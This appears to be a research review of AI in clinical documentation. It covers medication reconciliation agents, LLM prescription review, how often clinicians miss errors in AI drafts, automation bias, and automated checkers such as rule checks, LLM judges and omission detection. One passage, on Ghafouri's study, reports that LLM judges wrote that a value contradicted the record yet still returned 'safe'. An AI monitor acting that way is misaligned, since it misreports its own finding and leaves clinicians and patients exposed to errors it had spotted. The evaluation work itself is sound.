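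The conditions were favourable, with quiet rooms, new labels and patients who took only three to five medicines. In the fields about drugs, 34 of 1,860 entries (1.8%) were wrong or missing. At that rate, a list of ten drugs with five fields each would have about one error. Accuracy for strength and form ranged from 86% to 100% across pharmacists, perhaps because some showed the packages to the camera more clearly.

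Every simulated patient had packages to show, but many real patients arrive without any. A package also shows only what the pharmacy supplied. The man in the example might still have a box of apixaban at home, and a camera would read its label correctly, but someone would have to ask whether he still takes it.

*A conversational artificial intelligence agent for medication reconciliation and review* describes a voice agent that goes through the medication list with the patient, who can confirm, correct, remove or add drugs. In user testing, the agent could handle all four actions. Its underlying model extracted details from prescriptions with 98.3% accuracy, but that figure doesn't measure how often the conversation would find a drug that a real patient had stopped taking.

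### How well people do the same work

Physicians omit many medications when they take medication histories. In *The Role of the Clinical Pharmacist in Hospital Admission Medication Reconciliation*, pharmacists recorded 334 medications for 65 patients on admission, and physicians recorded 189. The researchers counted 145 unintentional discrepancies, which equals the difference between the two totals, so most were probably drugs the physicians had missed. They also cite a study of 286 patients in which physicians did better, recording 2,548 medications to the pharmacists' 3,085. Both studies used the pharmacists' lists as the standard, so neither shows what the pharmacists missed.

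Less experienced staff make errors too. *Effect of Pharmacy Student Peer Supervision on the Accuracy of Admission Medication* covers 317 reconciliations by pharmacy students in Lille. Pharmacists found an average of 1.5 errors in each. Having a second student check the work first was clearly worthwhile. It cut the pharmacist's time from 23 minutes to 11 and lowered the average number of errors, but still left 0.9 per patient for the pharmacist to find.

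Someone has to act on a medication history, however quickly and carefully it is taken. *Partnered Pharmacist Medication Charting for Children and Young People* compares usual hospital care with two alternatives. In one, staff took the medication history early. In the other, a pharmacist also worked with the doctor to write the drug orders.

| | Usual care | Early history | Partnered charting |
|---|---|---|---|
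| Patients | 126 | 122 | 103 |
| Median time to medication history | 26.7 hours | 2.6 hours | 2.8 hours |
| Reconciliation completed | 19.0% | 26.2% | 98.1% |
| Patients with a medication error | 70.6% | 50.8% | 5.8% |
| Patients with a high- or extreme-risk error | 39.7% | 23.8% | 1.9% |

Half the patients who had an early history but no partnered charting still had an error. When a pharmacist also helped to write the orders, only 6% did, although the history was no faster. Nearly all the research on AI covers the history, so software that produced a perfect one in seconds might still leave a hospital with an error rate closer to 50% than to 6%. The study was retrospective and not randomized, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the improvement.

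Discrepancies that are found aren't always corrected, either. *Roles and impact of pharmacy technicians on hospital wards*, a systematic review, includes a study that found 629 reconciliation discrepancies, about three per patient. Prescribers accepted and corrected 45% of them, compared with 96% of the 860 prescribing errors in the same study. Some of the uncorrected discrepancies may have been deliberate changes, in which case flagging them took time without improving the medication list.

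It is also uncertain how much reconciliation helps patients. Petch cites one review in which pharmacist-led programmes reduced readmissions and another that found no significant reduction. A Cochrane review rated the evidence as very low certainty. A tool that finds more discrepancies has therefore not yet been shown to prevent harm.

### Prescription review is a different task

In reconciliation, the reviewer checks whether the medication list is accurate and whether any differences between it and the hospital's orders are intentional. This can catch a drug the patient has stopped taking, even if the drug would be a sensible prescription. In prescription review, the reviewer checks whether the patient should be taking these drugs at these doses, which can catch a dangerous combination on an accurate list. Two studies tested language models on prescription review, so their results don't transfer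 directly to reconciliation.

*Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested six pharmacists on fictional cases from 16 specialties, some with help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and some without. The 40 cases contained 91 prescribing errors, and 33 of the cases had already been through medication reconciliation. Pharmacists scored by identifying the problem and proposing a suitable and safe response. They averaged 61% with the model and 46% alone.

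With so few pharmacists, that difference could easily be due to chance. A test comparing pharmacists alone, the model alone and the two together gave p = 0.38. With the model's help, pharmacists identified 43% of dosing errors, compared with 52% without it, although they did better on every other type of problem. With the model, they also caught 66% of the errors that could cause serious harm, about 1.5 times the share they caught alone. If the decline in dosing is real, a hospital using the model could catch more errors overall but miss more dosing errors, which are among the most common.

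A model can correctly flag a patient as having a medication problem but misidentify the problem. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on the coded records of 277 patients in north-west England. An experienced clinician assessed the output. The table covers the 206 patients the clinician judged to have a problem.

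| What the model got right | Patients | Share of the 206 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged the patient | 206 | 100% |
| Also named all the problems correctly | 121 | 58.7% |
| Also proposed a fully correct response | 71 | 34.5% |

The model also correctly left 59 of the other 71 patients unflagged, so its output was fully correct for 130 of the 277 (46.9%).

The 100% figure overstates the model's performance. The clinician saw the model's output before deciding whether there was a problem, and Normand and colleagues estimate that this inflated agreement. When they reran the model, patients it had not initially flagged stayed unflagged only 63% of the time. The researchers had also chosen many of the patients because they were likely to have problems, and a program that flagged everyone would have been right for 74% of them.

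Better drug information would fix only some of the failures. Of the 178 failures the researchers classified, 25 were factual mistakes and 153 came from applying rules without regard to the patient or to how care works in practice. The model also scored lower for patients on more drugs, averaging 0.83 out of 1 for those on up to four and 0.65 for those on 15 or more.

Several of these failures would matter in reconciliation too. The model sometimes took a prescription record as proof that the patient was using the drug, as in the apixaban example. In another case, an 80-year-old woman with frailty and heart failure had stopped four heart drugs nine months earlier, so they would look like omissions on a medication list. The model recommended restarting all four, which the clinician considered inappropriate for her.

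The model also misread correct lists. One woman had prescriptions for both 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg ramipril tablets because no single tablet provides her 3.75 mg dose. The model flagged this as a duplication and recommended stopping the 1.25 mg tablet, which would have cut her dose by a third.

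## What clinicians catch and miss when they review AI drafts

Clinicians are supposed to correct these errors before they sign, but researchers know much less about how many they correct than about the errors themselves. Trials of AI scribes have mostly measured time and burnout. The most detailed experiment on missed errors used AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, and some of its results apply to notes better than others.

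### What trials of scribes have measured

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomized trial of 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties. From November 2024 to January 2025, a third of them had Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a third had a scribe called Nabla, and a third wrote notes as usual. Physicians with Nabla cut their time on notes by 9.5% compared with those who wrote notes as usual. The reduction with DAX was 1.7%, which could easily be chance. Survey answers about burnout and workload improved somewhat with both scribes, but the researchers want larger trials to confirm this.

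Physicians also rated how often they found clinically significant inaccuracies. On a five-point scale, the average was 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla, or "occasionally". These ratings exclude any errors the physicians missed. Physicians used a scribe in about 15,000 visits, but the trial's outcomes did not include a comparison of signed notes with the conversations, so they do not show what share of errors physicians caught.

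More recent work hasn't filled the gap for visit notes. Relying on clinicians' review makes sense only if they can find the errors and actually do the review. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, conclude that the published evidence addresses neither condition. They cite a study of 8,581 clinicians in which scribe users saved an average of 13 minutes in the electronic record per eight scheduled hours, while resident physicians saved 94. Some of that time was presumably saved by typing less and some may have been saved by checking less, but a time log doesn't show how much came from each.

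In the paediatric emergency department trial described earlier, doctors caught 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations in discharge summaries, or 27% (95% interval 13% to 48%). This result covers only one narrow kind of error.

### Four planted errors in 18 messages

The fullest measurement comes from a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine* that planted errors in AI drafts. It was led by Joshua Biro, who also led the scribe test that supplied the four classes of error. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed 18 messages from fictitious patients. Each message came with an AI-drafted reply, which the physician could edit before "sending" it.

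Four of the replies contained an error. Two errors were factual: a misspelled drug name and outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two were omissions. One reply failed to convey the urgency of a possible blood clot. Another gave general advice about stomach viruses to the parent of a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

Twenty physicians who reviewed four faulty AI-drafted replies to patient portal messages missed about two-thirds of the errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 35% to 45% of them (seven to nine physicians) sent each reply unedited, and only one corrected all four. epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to address each error adequately. At least four physicians therefore edited each reply without adequately fixing its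 error, so an edit is weak evidence that the reviewer found the error.

The physicians did not seem to realize how much they had missed. In a survey after the task, 90% said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use.

### Whether people miss omissions more often

Many researchers believe that omissions are harder to catch than other errors. Biro based this argument on the difference between recall and recognition. O'Kane and colleagues repeat the idea in their review, as do Biro and Ratwani in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, which also describes the message experiment.

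The experiment gives the claim little support. Five physicians caught the ketoacidosis omission, and five to seven caught each of the other errors. Physicians therefore caught the two omissions in 10 to 12 of 40 chances (25% to 30%) and the two factual errors in 10 to 14 of 40 (25% to 35%).

The study is small. If the true counts were 12 and 14, the difference of five percentage points would have a margin of about 20 points either way. Physicians could be considerably worse at catching omissions, or somewhat better, and the experiment would probably not have shown it. The experiment also used only two errors of each kind, so the result depends on which errors the researchers chose. A less familiar drug name or a more obvious case of ketoacidosis could have changed which kind physicians caught more often.

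Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, take the experiment as a sign that people miss omissions and factual errors at similar rates, whereas LLM judges are much worse at catching omissions than factual errors. They call the comparison only indicative, because they had no human reviewers of their own and the message study involved a different task.

### How far messages stand in for notes

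A physician checking a reply to a patient can see the whole source, which is a short message. The omissions in the experiment were failures to draw the right conclusion from that message. The physicians didn't have to remember a conversation or search a chart, as reviewers of notes and summaries do. The argument about recall could therefore be right for notes, even though catch rates for messages were about equal. No published experiment has tested it on a task where recall matters.

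The catch rate may also differ in practice because the physicians in the experiment had never met the patients, while a doctor who signs a visit note was in the room. Having been there should help the doctor catch invented examinations and errors in doses discussed a few minutes earlier, but it helps less with discharge summaries.

Errors were also more common in the experiment than serious errors are in some real drafts. Four of the 18 replies (22%) were faulty, whereas the Davis physicians reported a serious error in 5.3% of the scribe drafts they rated. If reviewers become less alert when errors are rare, they could miss a larger share of them in a clinic than in the experiment. But they might also take more care with a real patient than with a fictitious one.

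The experiment is good evidence that experienced physicians can read a short, faulty draft and approve it. The two-thirds figure is a poor estimate of what they would miss in a visit note, where the rate could be much higher or lower.

### Two experiments with discharge documents

Two studies come closer to documentation, although neither gives a general catch rate. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, from New York University, ten residents edited hospital course summaries for 100 admissions. They had ten minutes per patient to read the chart and three to improve the text, and were not told whether a physician or a model had written it. Eight senior physicians, who were also not told which was which, then compared the edited versions in pairs.

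The senior physicians found the edited AI versions more complete. On confabulation, they preferred the version that began as a physician's text in 52 of 200 comparisons, preferred the one that began as an AI draft in 19, and saw no difference in the other 129. Most of the 52 differences were slight, and the reviewers attributed many of the confabulations in the AI versions to awkward wording or events in the wrong order.

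The researchers describe this as the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors than they do now. A simpler possible explanation is that the AI drafts started with more confabulations and the residents removed the same share from both kinds of text. The study can't rule this out because nobody counted the confabulations before editing. The residents were also told to use those three minutes to make each text complete, concise and cohesive as well as accurate.

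The drafting tool, an early one from December 2023, summarized each note and then summarized the summaries. The researchers attribute many of the chronology errors to this method. Newer models can read more of the chart at once, so residents today would probably have fewer such errors to find.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested six emergency physicians in Seoul on 50 past cases. The physicians first wrote every discharge note without help. After an hour's break, they edited a small language model's drafts for the same cases, in a different order.

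One draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed this addition (83%, with an interval of roughly 44% to 97%), and the one who left it in was the least experienced. This result covers only one error, and the physicians had an unusual advantage because they had written their own note about the same patient earlier in the experiment. They spent a median of 32 seconds on each assisted note, compared with 69.5 seconds on each unassisted one.

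The 50 drafts also contained six omissions. Song and colleagues found that 21 of 36 notes written by physicians without help left out the same items, and they infer that the missing facts were unimportant. Doctors and models may also tend to overlook the same things, which would make doctors a poor safeguard against those omissions. The published audit reports whether physicians removed the invented procedure but not whether they restored the missing facts, so it can't settle the question.

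Independent physicians rated the unedited drafts slightly higher than the edited versions for correctness (4.45 against 4.38 out of 5) and completeness (4.34 against 4.23). Reviewers may have deleted correct details while shortening the notes. But the raters saw each unedited draft six times, and both differences were no longer significant when Song and colleagues used only the first rating of each case.

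Human review has worked much better on notes drafted by speech recognition. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. If these figures are shares of notes, reviewers cleared the errors from about seven in eight of the affected notes. These errors are probably easier to spot than a plausible wrong dose, because speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in the sentence.

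These results differ too much to average. The two most relevant figures for plausible-looking errors are the 25% to 35% for patient messages and the 27% for abbreviations. Until an organisation has tested its own reviewers, it would be prudent to assume that they miss more than half of these errors.

### Automation bias

None of the documentation experiments isolated the effect of a single condition, such as reading time, so they show that clinicians miss errors but not why. Most of the evidence for the usual explanations comes from studies of diagnosis and medical imaging.

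*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes the clearest measurement of automation bias, a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

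| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could see the mammogram throughout, so access to the source was not enough to protect them from wrong suggestions. But the effect may not be the same size for notes. Radiologists have good reason to take advice when a mammogram is ambiguous, whereas a doctor who clearly remembers a patient saying 5 mg has less reason to accept 10 mg. The suggestions in the experiment were also wrong far more often than those of AI systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the ratings.

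People may defer to human advice much as they do to AI advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. A senior doctor who signs a junior colleague's summary may therefore also defer to it too much.

An eye-tracking study may be more relevant to omissions. Ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Clinicians reviewing a draft note could similarly miss a symptom it leaves out, since their attention may stay on what the draft does mention. No one has tested this with notes, and the imaging study was small and used a set of cases with unusually many AI errors.

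### Trials of wrong advice from language models

A few recent experiments have given clinicians incorrect advice from a language model or another AI system. In one randomized trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians worked through six diagnostic cases and could choose to consult a model's suggestions. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. These physicians reasoned less accurately than the others, even though all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

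*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a larger simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them much more likely to reach the right decision, but incorrect advice left them less accurate than with no advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also reports signs of overreliance in a randomized simulation where physicians received suggestions during the consultation.

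But physicians don't accept everything a model offers. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked on complex cases with or without GPT-4. Their median score was 76% with access and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access evidently failed to obtain or use much of its good advice, perhaps because they asked the wrong questions or dismissed answers that contradicted their first impression.

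In all these studies, clinicians made a diagnosis or a decision with advice from AI. A clinician who reviews an AI-drafted note starts with a finished document and can sign it without forming a view on each sentence. That could make wrong text easier to accept than wrong advice, but these studies didn't test that.

### Rare errors

A second explanation is that reviewers stop looking carefully when they seldom find errors. Biro and colleagues suggest that this happened in the message experiment because most replies were fine. Medical Economics reports that they link it to vigilance decrement and to the finding that people monitor a system less closely as it becomes more reliable.

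Vigilance declines over a session, while complacency about a reliable tool could affect even the first note of the day. An experiment could distinguish these two effects by varying the number and position of planted errors, but the message study used one set of 18 replies with four errors.

The effect matters more as drafts improve, because a physician who has just signed several good notes has little reason to expect a bad one. Taylor and colleagues report that the Davis physicians left 14.9% of AI notes unedited, though many of those notes may have needed no changes.

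Suppose a software update halves serious errors in AI drafts from 10 to 5 per 100 notes. If doctors still catch 50% of them, the number left after review falls from 5 to 2.5. If doctors relax and catch only 30%, 3.5 remain. The update still makes the notes safer, but it cuts the errors left after review by 30% instead of 50%. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured how the catch rate changes as an AI scribe gets better.

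### Fluent text

Readers often take clumsy writing as a sign that something is wrong, but language models rarely write clumsily. Maxim Topaz told Federal Practitioner that the models tend to fill gaps with plausible language, which can hide omissions and make errors harder to catch. Raka and colleagues write that composing a note forces clinicians to decide what matters and how the facts fit together, whereas a polished draft encourages them to accept it quickly.

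A plausible draft can also make it harder to think of an alternative. Biro and Ratwani call this functional fixedness, and the ketoacidosis reply is a good example. Stomach viruses are a common cause of vomiting in children, so a physician who reads the draft first has a reasonable cause in mind before considering a dangerous one. Confirmation bias could have the same result if the physician already suspected a virus.

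Some evidence from routine messaging fits this account. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) describes an automated checker for drafted replies. Its developers expected clinicians to reject drafts with obvious flaws but miss subtler errors of clinical reasoning. The checker found 0.27 errors per draft among the replies clinicians used, against a comparison figure of 0.69. Clinicians therefore seem to avoid many of the worst drafts, but they may also use AI more often for simple messages, which are easier to answer correctly. The overall rates also don't show which types of error got through.

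The contrast with speech recognition also suggests this, but those studies differ in more than fluency. None of the documentation experiments tested the effect of fluency directly by showing reviewers the same wrong fact in a polished note and in a clumsy one.

### Time pressure

Residents in the New York study had only three minutes to correct a hospital course, and the researchers acknowledge that the time limits may have increased the number of errors left in. They couldn't measure the effect because they had no comparison group with more time. The physicians in Seoul caught the invented splint while spending about half a minute on each note, but they already knew the cases.

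Time pressure may encourage reviewers to rely on the draft. Biro and Ratwani argue that automation bias is more common among overworked people. Time pressure also limits what even a sceptical reviewer can check. A doctor with three minutes can look up a few doses, but can't reread the notes from a 15-day stay to see what the summary left out.

These two effects call for different remedies. If the problem is overreliance, a warning or a change in how the software presents the draft might help. If doctors don't have enough time to read the source, a warning will only tell them about errors they have no time to find. The New York researchers also point out that nobody knows whether disclaimers, or requiring clinicians to attest that they have reviewed a draft, improve the documents.

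### No source to hand

Reviewers can't correct an error if they have nothing to check it against. Unlike the other explanations, this one applies even when the clinician is fully alert and unhurried. The Davis physicians rated their notes from memory, so they had nothing to check a detail against if they had forgotten it.

Reviewers may also miss errors when they have only partial access to the source. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. A reviewer working from a long chart may therefore accept an unfamiliar statement that they would have checked if the original note were one click away.

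After the New York study, the researchers worked with Epic to add citations like those in the Stanford drafts. These links differ from explanations, in which an AI system gives reasons for its answer. Sánchez warns that persuasive explanations can increase trust without helping clinicians tell right answers from wrong ones. A link is useful only if the clinician opens it and reads the original, and a citation beside every sentence might reassure people who never open the links.

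### Whether experience and training help

Clinical experience seems to help reviewers catch AI errors, but far from all of them. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to reject a wrong suggestion and rate the image correctly, but they still rated most of those images incorrectly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with incorrect AI output more often than others do.

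The only evidence on how experience affects the review of documentation is one physician in Seoul who left an invented splint in a draft. This fits the pattern from other fields, but one case is too little for a hospital to assume that a senior doctor's signature makes a draft safe. In the message experiment, 19 of the 20 primary care physicians missed at least one error, though all were fully qualified.

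Experience with the software, however, could make review worse. The mammography experiment began with only ten correct suggestions, while a doctor who uses a scribe every day may see hundreds of good notes. Some evidence also suggests that people lose skill when they rely on AI. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland who began to use software that highlights possible growths during colonoscopy. In procedures without the software, they found a precancerous growth in 28.4% before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods, so changes in the patients or the season could explain part of the fall.

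Raka and colleagues also worry that doctors who have never learned to write notes unaided may not know what a complete note should contain, and would then have trouble noticing what a draft lacks. They recommend that trainees learn to write notes before they start editing AI drafts, and that they keep practising without AI afterwards. This is a reasonable precaution, especially as residents save so much time with scribes, but no trial has tested whether it helps them catch more errors.

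The evidence on training is just as thin. Wrong suggestions still misled the 44 physicians who had completed an AI course. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so it can't show whether the course helped.

General teaching about AI may also be the wrong kind of training. Raka and colleagues propose simulated visits followed by notes with planted errors, starting with one obvious type and moving to subtler ones. Trainees would estimate how well they had done, then see how many errors they had caught. That comparison could help people like the physicians in the message experiment, most of whom considered the drafts safe. The proposal is untested. Raka and colleagues found no explicit teaching about ambient scribes in the AI curricula they identified at leading US medical schools.

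Biro and Ratwani suggest changing the software instead, so that it highlights critical content such as drug names. This might have helped with the misspelled drug in their experiment, but it would not have helped with the child with ketoacidosis, because the draft didn't mention the condition. If reviewers respond to highlights as the breast-screening readers responded to prompts, they might also pay less attention to the rest of the draft.

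## Which errors automated checks can find

If clinicians miss more than half of the plausible-looking errors in a draft, software that finds even some of them would help. Fixed rules can check a value in the draft against the patient's record, and LLM judges can compare the draft with its source and flag problems. Both work best on text in the draft, so they can find many wrong outputs and additions, but the reviewer still has to find most omissions.

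### Comparing the draft with structured fields

A structured field holds one kind of data, such as a dose, an allergy or a date of birth, in a fixed place. A rule that compares the field with the draft costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time. The check works only if the field is filled in and correct, and a value that was correct before the visit can change during it.

| Item in the draft | Compare with | When the comparison fails |
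|---|---|---|
| Dose | Current prescription | The doctor changed the dose today, or the patient takes a different one |
| Unit | Units in use for that drug or test | Both units are plausible |
| Allergy | Allergy list | The patient reported a new reaction, or nobody ever filled in the list |
| Name, sex, date of birth | Registration details | Someone opened the wrong patient's record |
| Date | Appointments, admissions and results | The event happened elsewhere |

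If the record lists ramipril 5 mg and the draft lists 10 mg, a rule that compares the two will flag the mismatch. But if the doctor raised the dose to 10 mg during the call, the rule will flag a correct draft and pass an incorrect one that still lists 5 mg.

Automated rules are safer for facts that a consultation rarely changes, such as the patient's name and sex. In about a fifth of the faulty notes in the 2026 scribe audit, the only errors were invented identities and dates, so checks on those fields could have caught every error in at most that share of the notes.

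Software also has to find the value in the draft's free text before it can compare anything. *Dossier fact checking in electronic health records while preserving patient privacy* describes a system in which a language model turns a written claim into a database query without access to the patient's record. A doctor can then read the rows the query returns.

Rules do worse when the source is also free text. Hooman, Nigam and colleagues (2026), in *VERGE*, searched 578 clinical notes for six bowel-related symptoms and a family history of colorectal cancer. A rule-based program found only 61.3% of the findings that a clinician had marked as present. One difficulty is that notes contradict themselves, as when a template denies a symptom that the history describes. The words of a claim can also appear in the source without supporting the claim, as "rectal bleeding" does in "denies rectal bleeding".

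### Rules and LLM judges on the same errors

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) tested a rule-based checker and six open-weight LLM judges on the same errors. The study used AI agents that look up results and place orders in a simulated patient record, so it is only indirect evidence about notes. Ghafouri made 416 copies of 193 correct action sequences and put one error in each copy.

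| Error | Cases | Rules | Average judge | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 99% | 100% |
| Order conflicts with a lab result | 60 | 100% | 78% | 85% |
| Required lab check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 70% | 49% | 35% |
| Action reported but never carried out | 60 | 100% | 80% | 90% |
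| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 60 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| All errors | 416 | 71% | 84% | 87% |

The rules caught every case of five error types but no wrong codes, apparently because no rule checked whether a valid code was the right one. The rules and a majority of judges together caught 97% of the errors. We can't tell how often the rules would flag correct work, because Ghafouri included a sequence as correct only if it had passed them.

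The judges did worst on misreported values, the error type closest to wrong outputs in a note. In 9 of 40 passed cases that Ghafouri reviewed, the judge wrote in its explanation that the value contradicted the record but still gave a verdict of "safe". A rule that flags any mismatch between the two numbers would not pass these cases.

The rule for actions that never happened could also help catch visit notes that record a planned test as done, because software can look for the test result.

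Like human reviewers, the judges needed to see the source. When they saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct sequences and couldn't tell them from faulty ones with the same answer. Medical training didn't guarantee better results. MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma model, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the general version of the same size missed none.

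Even a good judge produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Ghafouri calculates that only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be real if 1% of cases contained an error, and 63% if 5% did.

### Dividing fields between software and people

Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026), in *Who Fails Where?*, propose dividing review by type of field. They had language models fill in 185 fields from each of 49 ultrasound reports on endometriosis. A small open-weight OpenAI model performed best. The last column is the number of fields multiplied by that model's error rate.

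| Type of field | Fields | Correct | Expected errors per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2 | 97.3% | 0.05 |
| Numeric | 6 | 92.7% | 0.4 |
| Free text | 19 | 80.0% | 3.8 |
| Choice from a list | 157 | 77.3% | 35.6 |

One proposal is to have rules check dates and numbers and send only the exceptions to a person, who would also read every field that depends on interpretation, such as whether the report confirms a finding or rules it out. This division is sensible, but it would save little work here because dates and numbers account for only 1% to 2% of the errors. It should save more on a medication list, where most entries have a dose. Even there, a rule that checks only a number's format will miss a wrong dose that looks plausible.

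The error rates are uncertain because the table adds up to about 40 errors per report, while the model's overall accuracy of 86.0% implies about 26. The two figures must come from different calculations. A research assistant doing the same work by hand got 98.4% of fields right, or about three errors per report. In a typical error, the assistant read a measurement correctly but failed to split it across three fields, which a rule could also catch.

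Accuracy also varied between reports and fell below 65% for a few with unusual layouts or many negative findings. Li and colleagues suggest sending such reports for full review, because a reviewer who expects occasional errors may not notice that a third of the fields are wrong.

### Checking the statements in a hospital course

A hospital course is mostly free text, so a checker has to interpret it. The one in *VeriFact* works in three steps:

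1. A language model splits the summary into short statements, such as "The patient was intubated due to worsening septic shock", and does the same with the notes in the chart.
2. For each statement in the summary, a search picks out the most relevant statements from the chart.
3. An LLM judge decides whether the chart supports the statement, contradicts it or doesn't address it.

In this example, the judge rejected the statement because, according to the nursing notes, staff had intubated the patient for a procedure. A hurried doctor could easily accept the original statement, since the patient did have septic shock.

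HLTH (2026) reports that the checker agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements from 100 patients' summaries, while the clinicians agreed with each other on at most 88.5%. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues published the final paper in *NEJM AI* in December 2025, according to the study's dataset page, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026).

These figures don't show that the checker is better than a clinician. The 93.2% is the checker's agreement with a majority verdict, settled by adjudication where necessary, while the 88.5% is individual clinicians' agreement with each other. A clinician would probably also agree more often with the majority than with one colleague. Because most statements were true, a checker could also agree with clinicians most of the time and still miss many of the false ones.

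Clinicians also had trouble agreeing on which statements were unsupported. When at least one of the three clinicians who read a statement marked it as unsupported, pairs of them agreed only 31% to 34% of the time. That is about what we would expect if one of the three usually disagreed with the other two.

The checker could still save a lot of time. The clinicians spent 1,618 hours on 13,290 statements, or about 2.4 minutes per statement for each clinician. At that rate, one person would need over an hour to check a summary with 30 statements. But the checker treats the chart as correct, so it will pass a wrong diagnosis copied from a progress note.

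### Why LLM judges miss omissions

A checker that examines only the statements in a summary can't detect a missing one. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues tested whether LLM judges do better when also asked what is missing. They built 500 pairs of visit notes, with the notes in each pair identical except for one error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the other 202.

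Every note was checked against its transcript because clinician-written notes weren't a reliable reference. All 98 clinician-written notes examined from two public datasets differed from their transcripts in important ways, with an average of 7 to 11 such differences per note.

The study's eight judge designs varied in whether the instructions mentioned completeness, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. The main measure, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the judge rates the faulty note lower, with ties counted as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The designs scored from 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

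In practice, an automated judge has no corrected copy to compare a note against. When judging notes one at a time, the best design that gave scores flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two designs that gave verdicts flagged over 40% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of complete notes.

Rewording the judge's instructions did little to improve its detection of omissions. The judge that the researchers' company uses in its product had an instruction not to count omissions as errors, and deleting it didn't help. Telling the judge to report omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, but the judge also flagged 12.1% of complete notes.

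These results partly reflect the model and its settings. The main judge, an OpenAI model, was set to answer without reasoning first. A Gemini model with minimal reasoning flagged 19.9% of notes with an omission and 2.1% of complete notes. The Gemini model was still much better at detecting added or altered facts (0.96) than omissions (0.68).

Fox and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that the judge can search the transcript for anything the note mentions, but has nothing to prompt a search for a fact the note leaves out.

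### Listing the facts first

The repair is to give the judge something to look up. It works in four steps:

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. Another model removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity.
3. The judge looks for each fact in the note and decides whether it is there in full, in part or not at all. A further check goes over any fact that seems to be missing.
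4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

The last step matters because one missing fact among 38 barely changes an average. On part of the test set, this rule caught 20.6% of notes with an omission, while averaging the same verdicts into a score caught 7.6%. Both methods wrongly flagged the same share of complete notes.

A cheaper version puts the whole method into one prompt and lets the model reason. It flags any note that scores below 10 out of 10.

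| | Separate steps | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Complete notes flagged (false alarms) | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Omissions flagged when the note restates the fact elsewhere | 0 of 57 | 4 of 57 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact and its severity | A score |

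The single prompt catches more errors, but it doesn't identify them, so the reviewer has to reread the whole note. Separate steps might identify a specific error, such as a missing clindamycin allergy, which takes far less time to check.

The software's severity grades are less reliable. A physician on the research team reviewed ten flagged facts and considered all of them clinically relevant, but at first rated only one as critical. After seeing more context, the physician rated six as critical.

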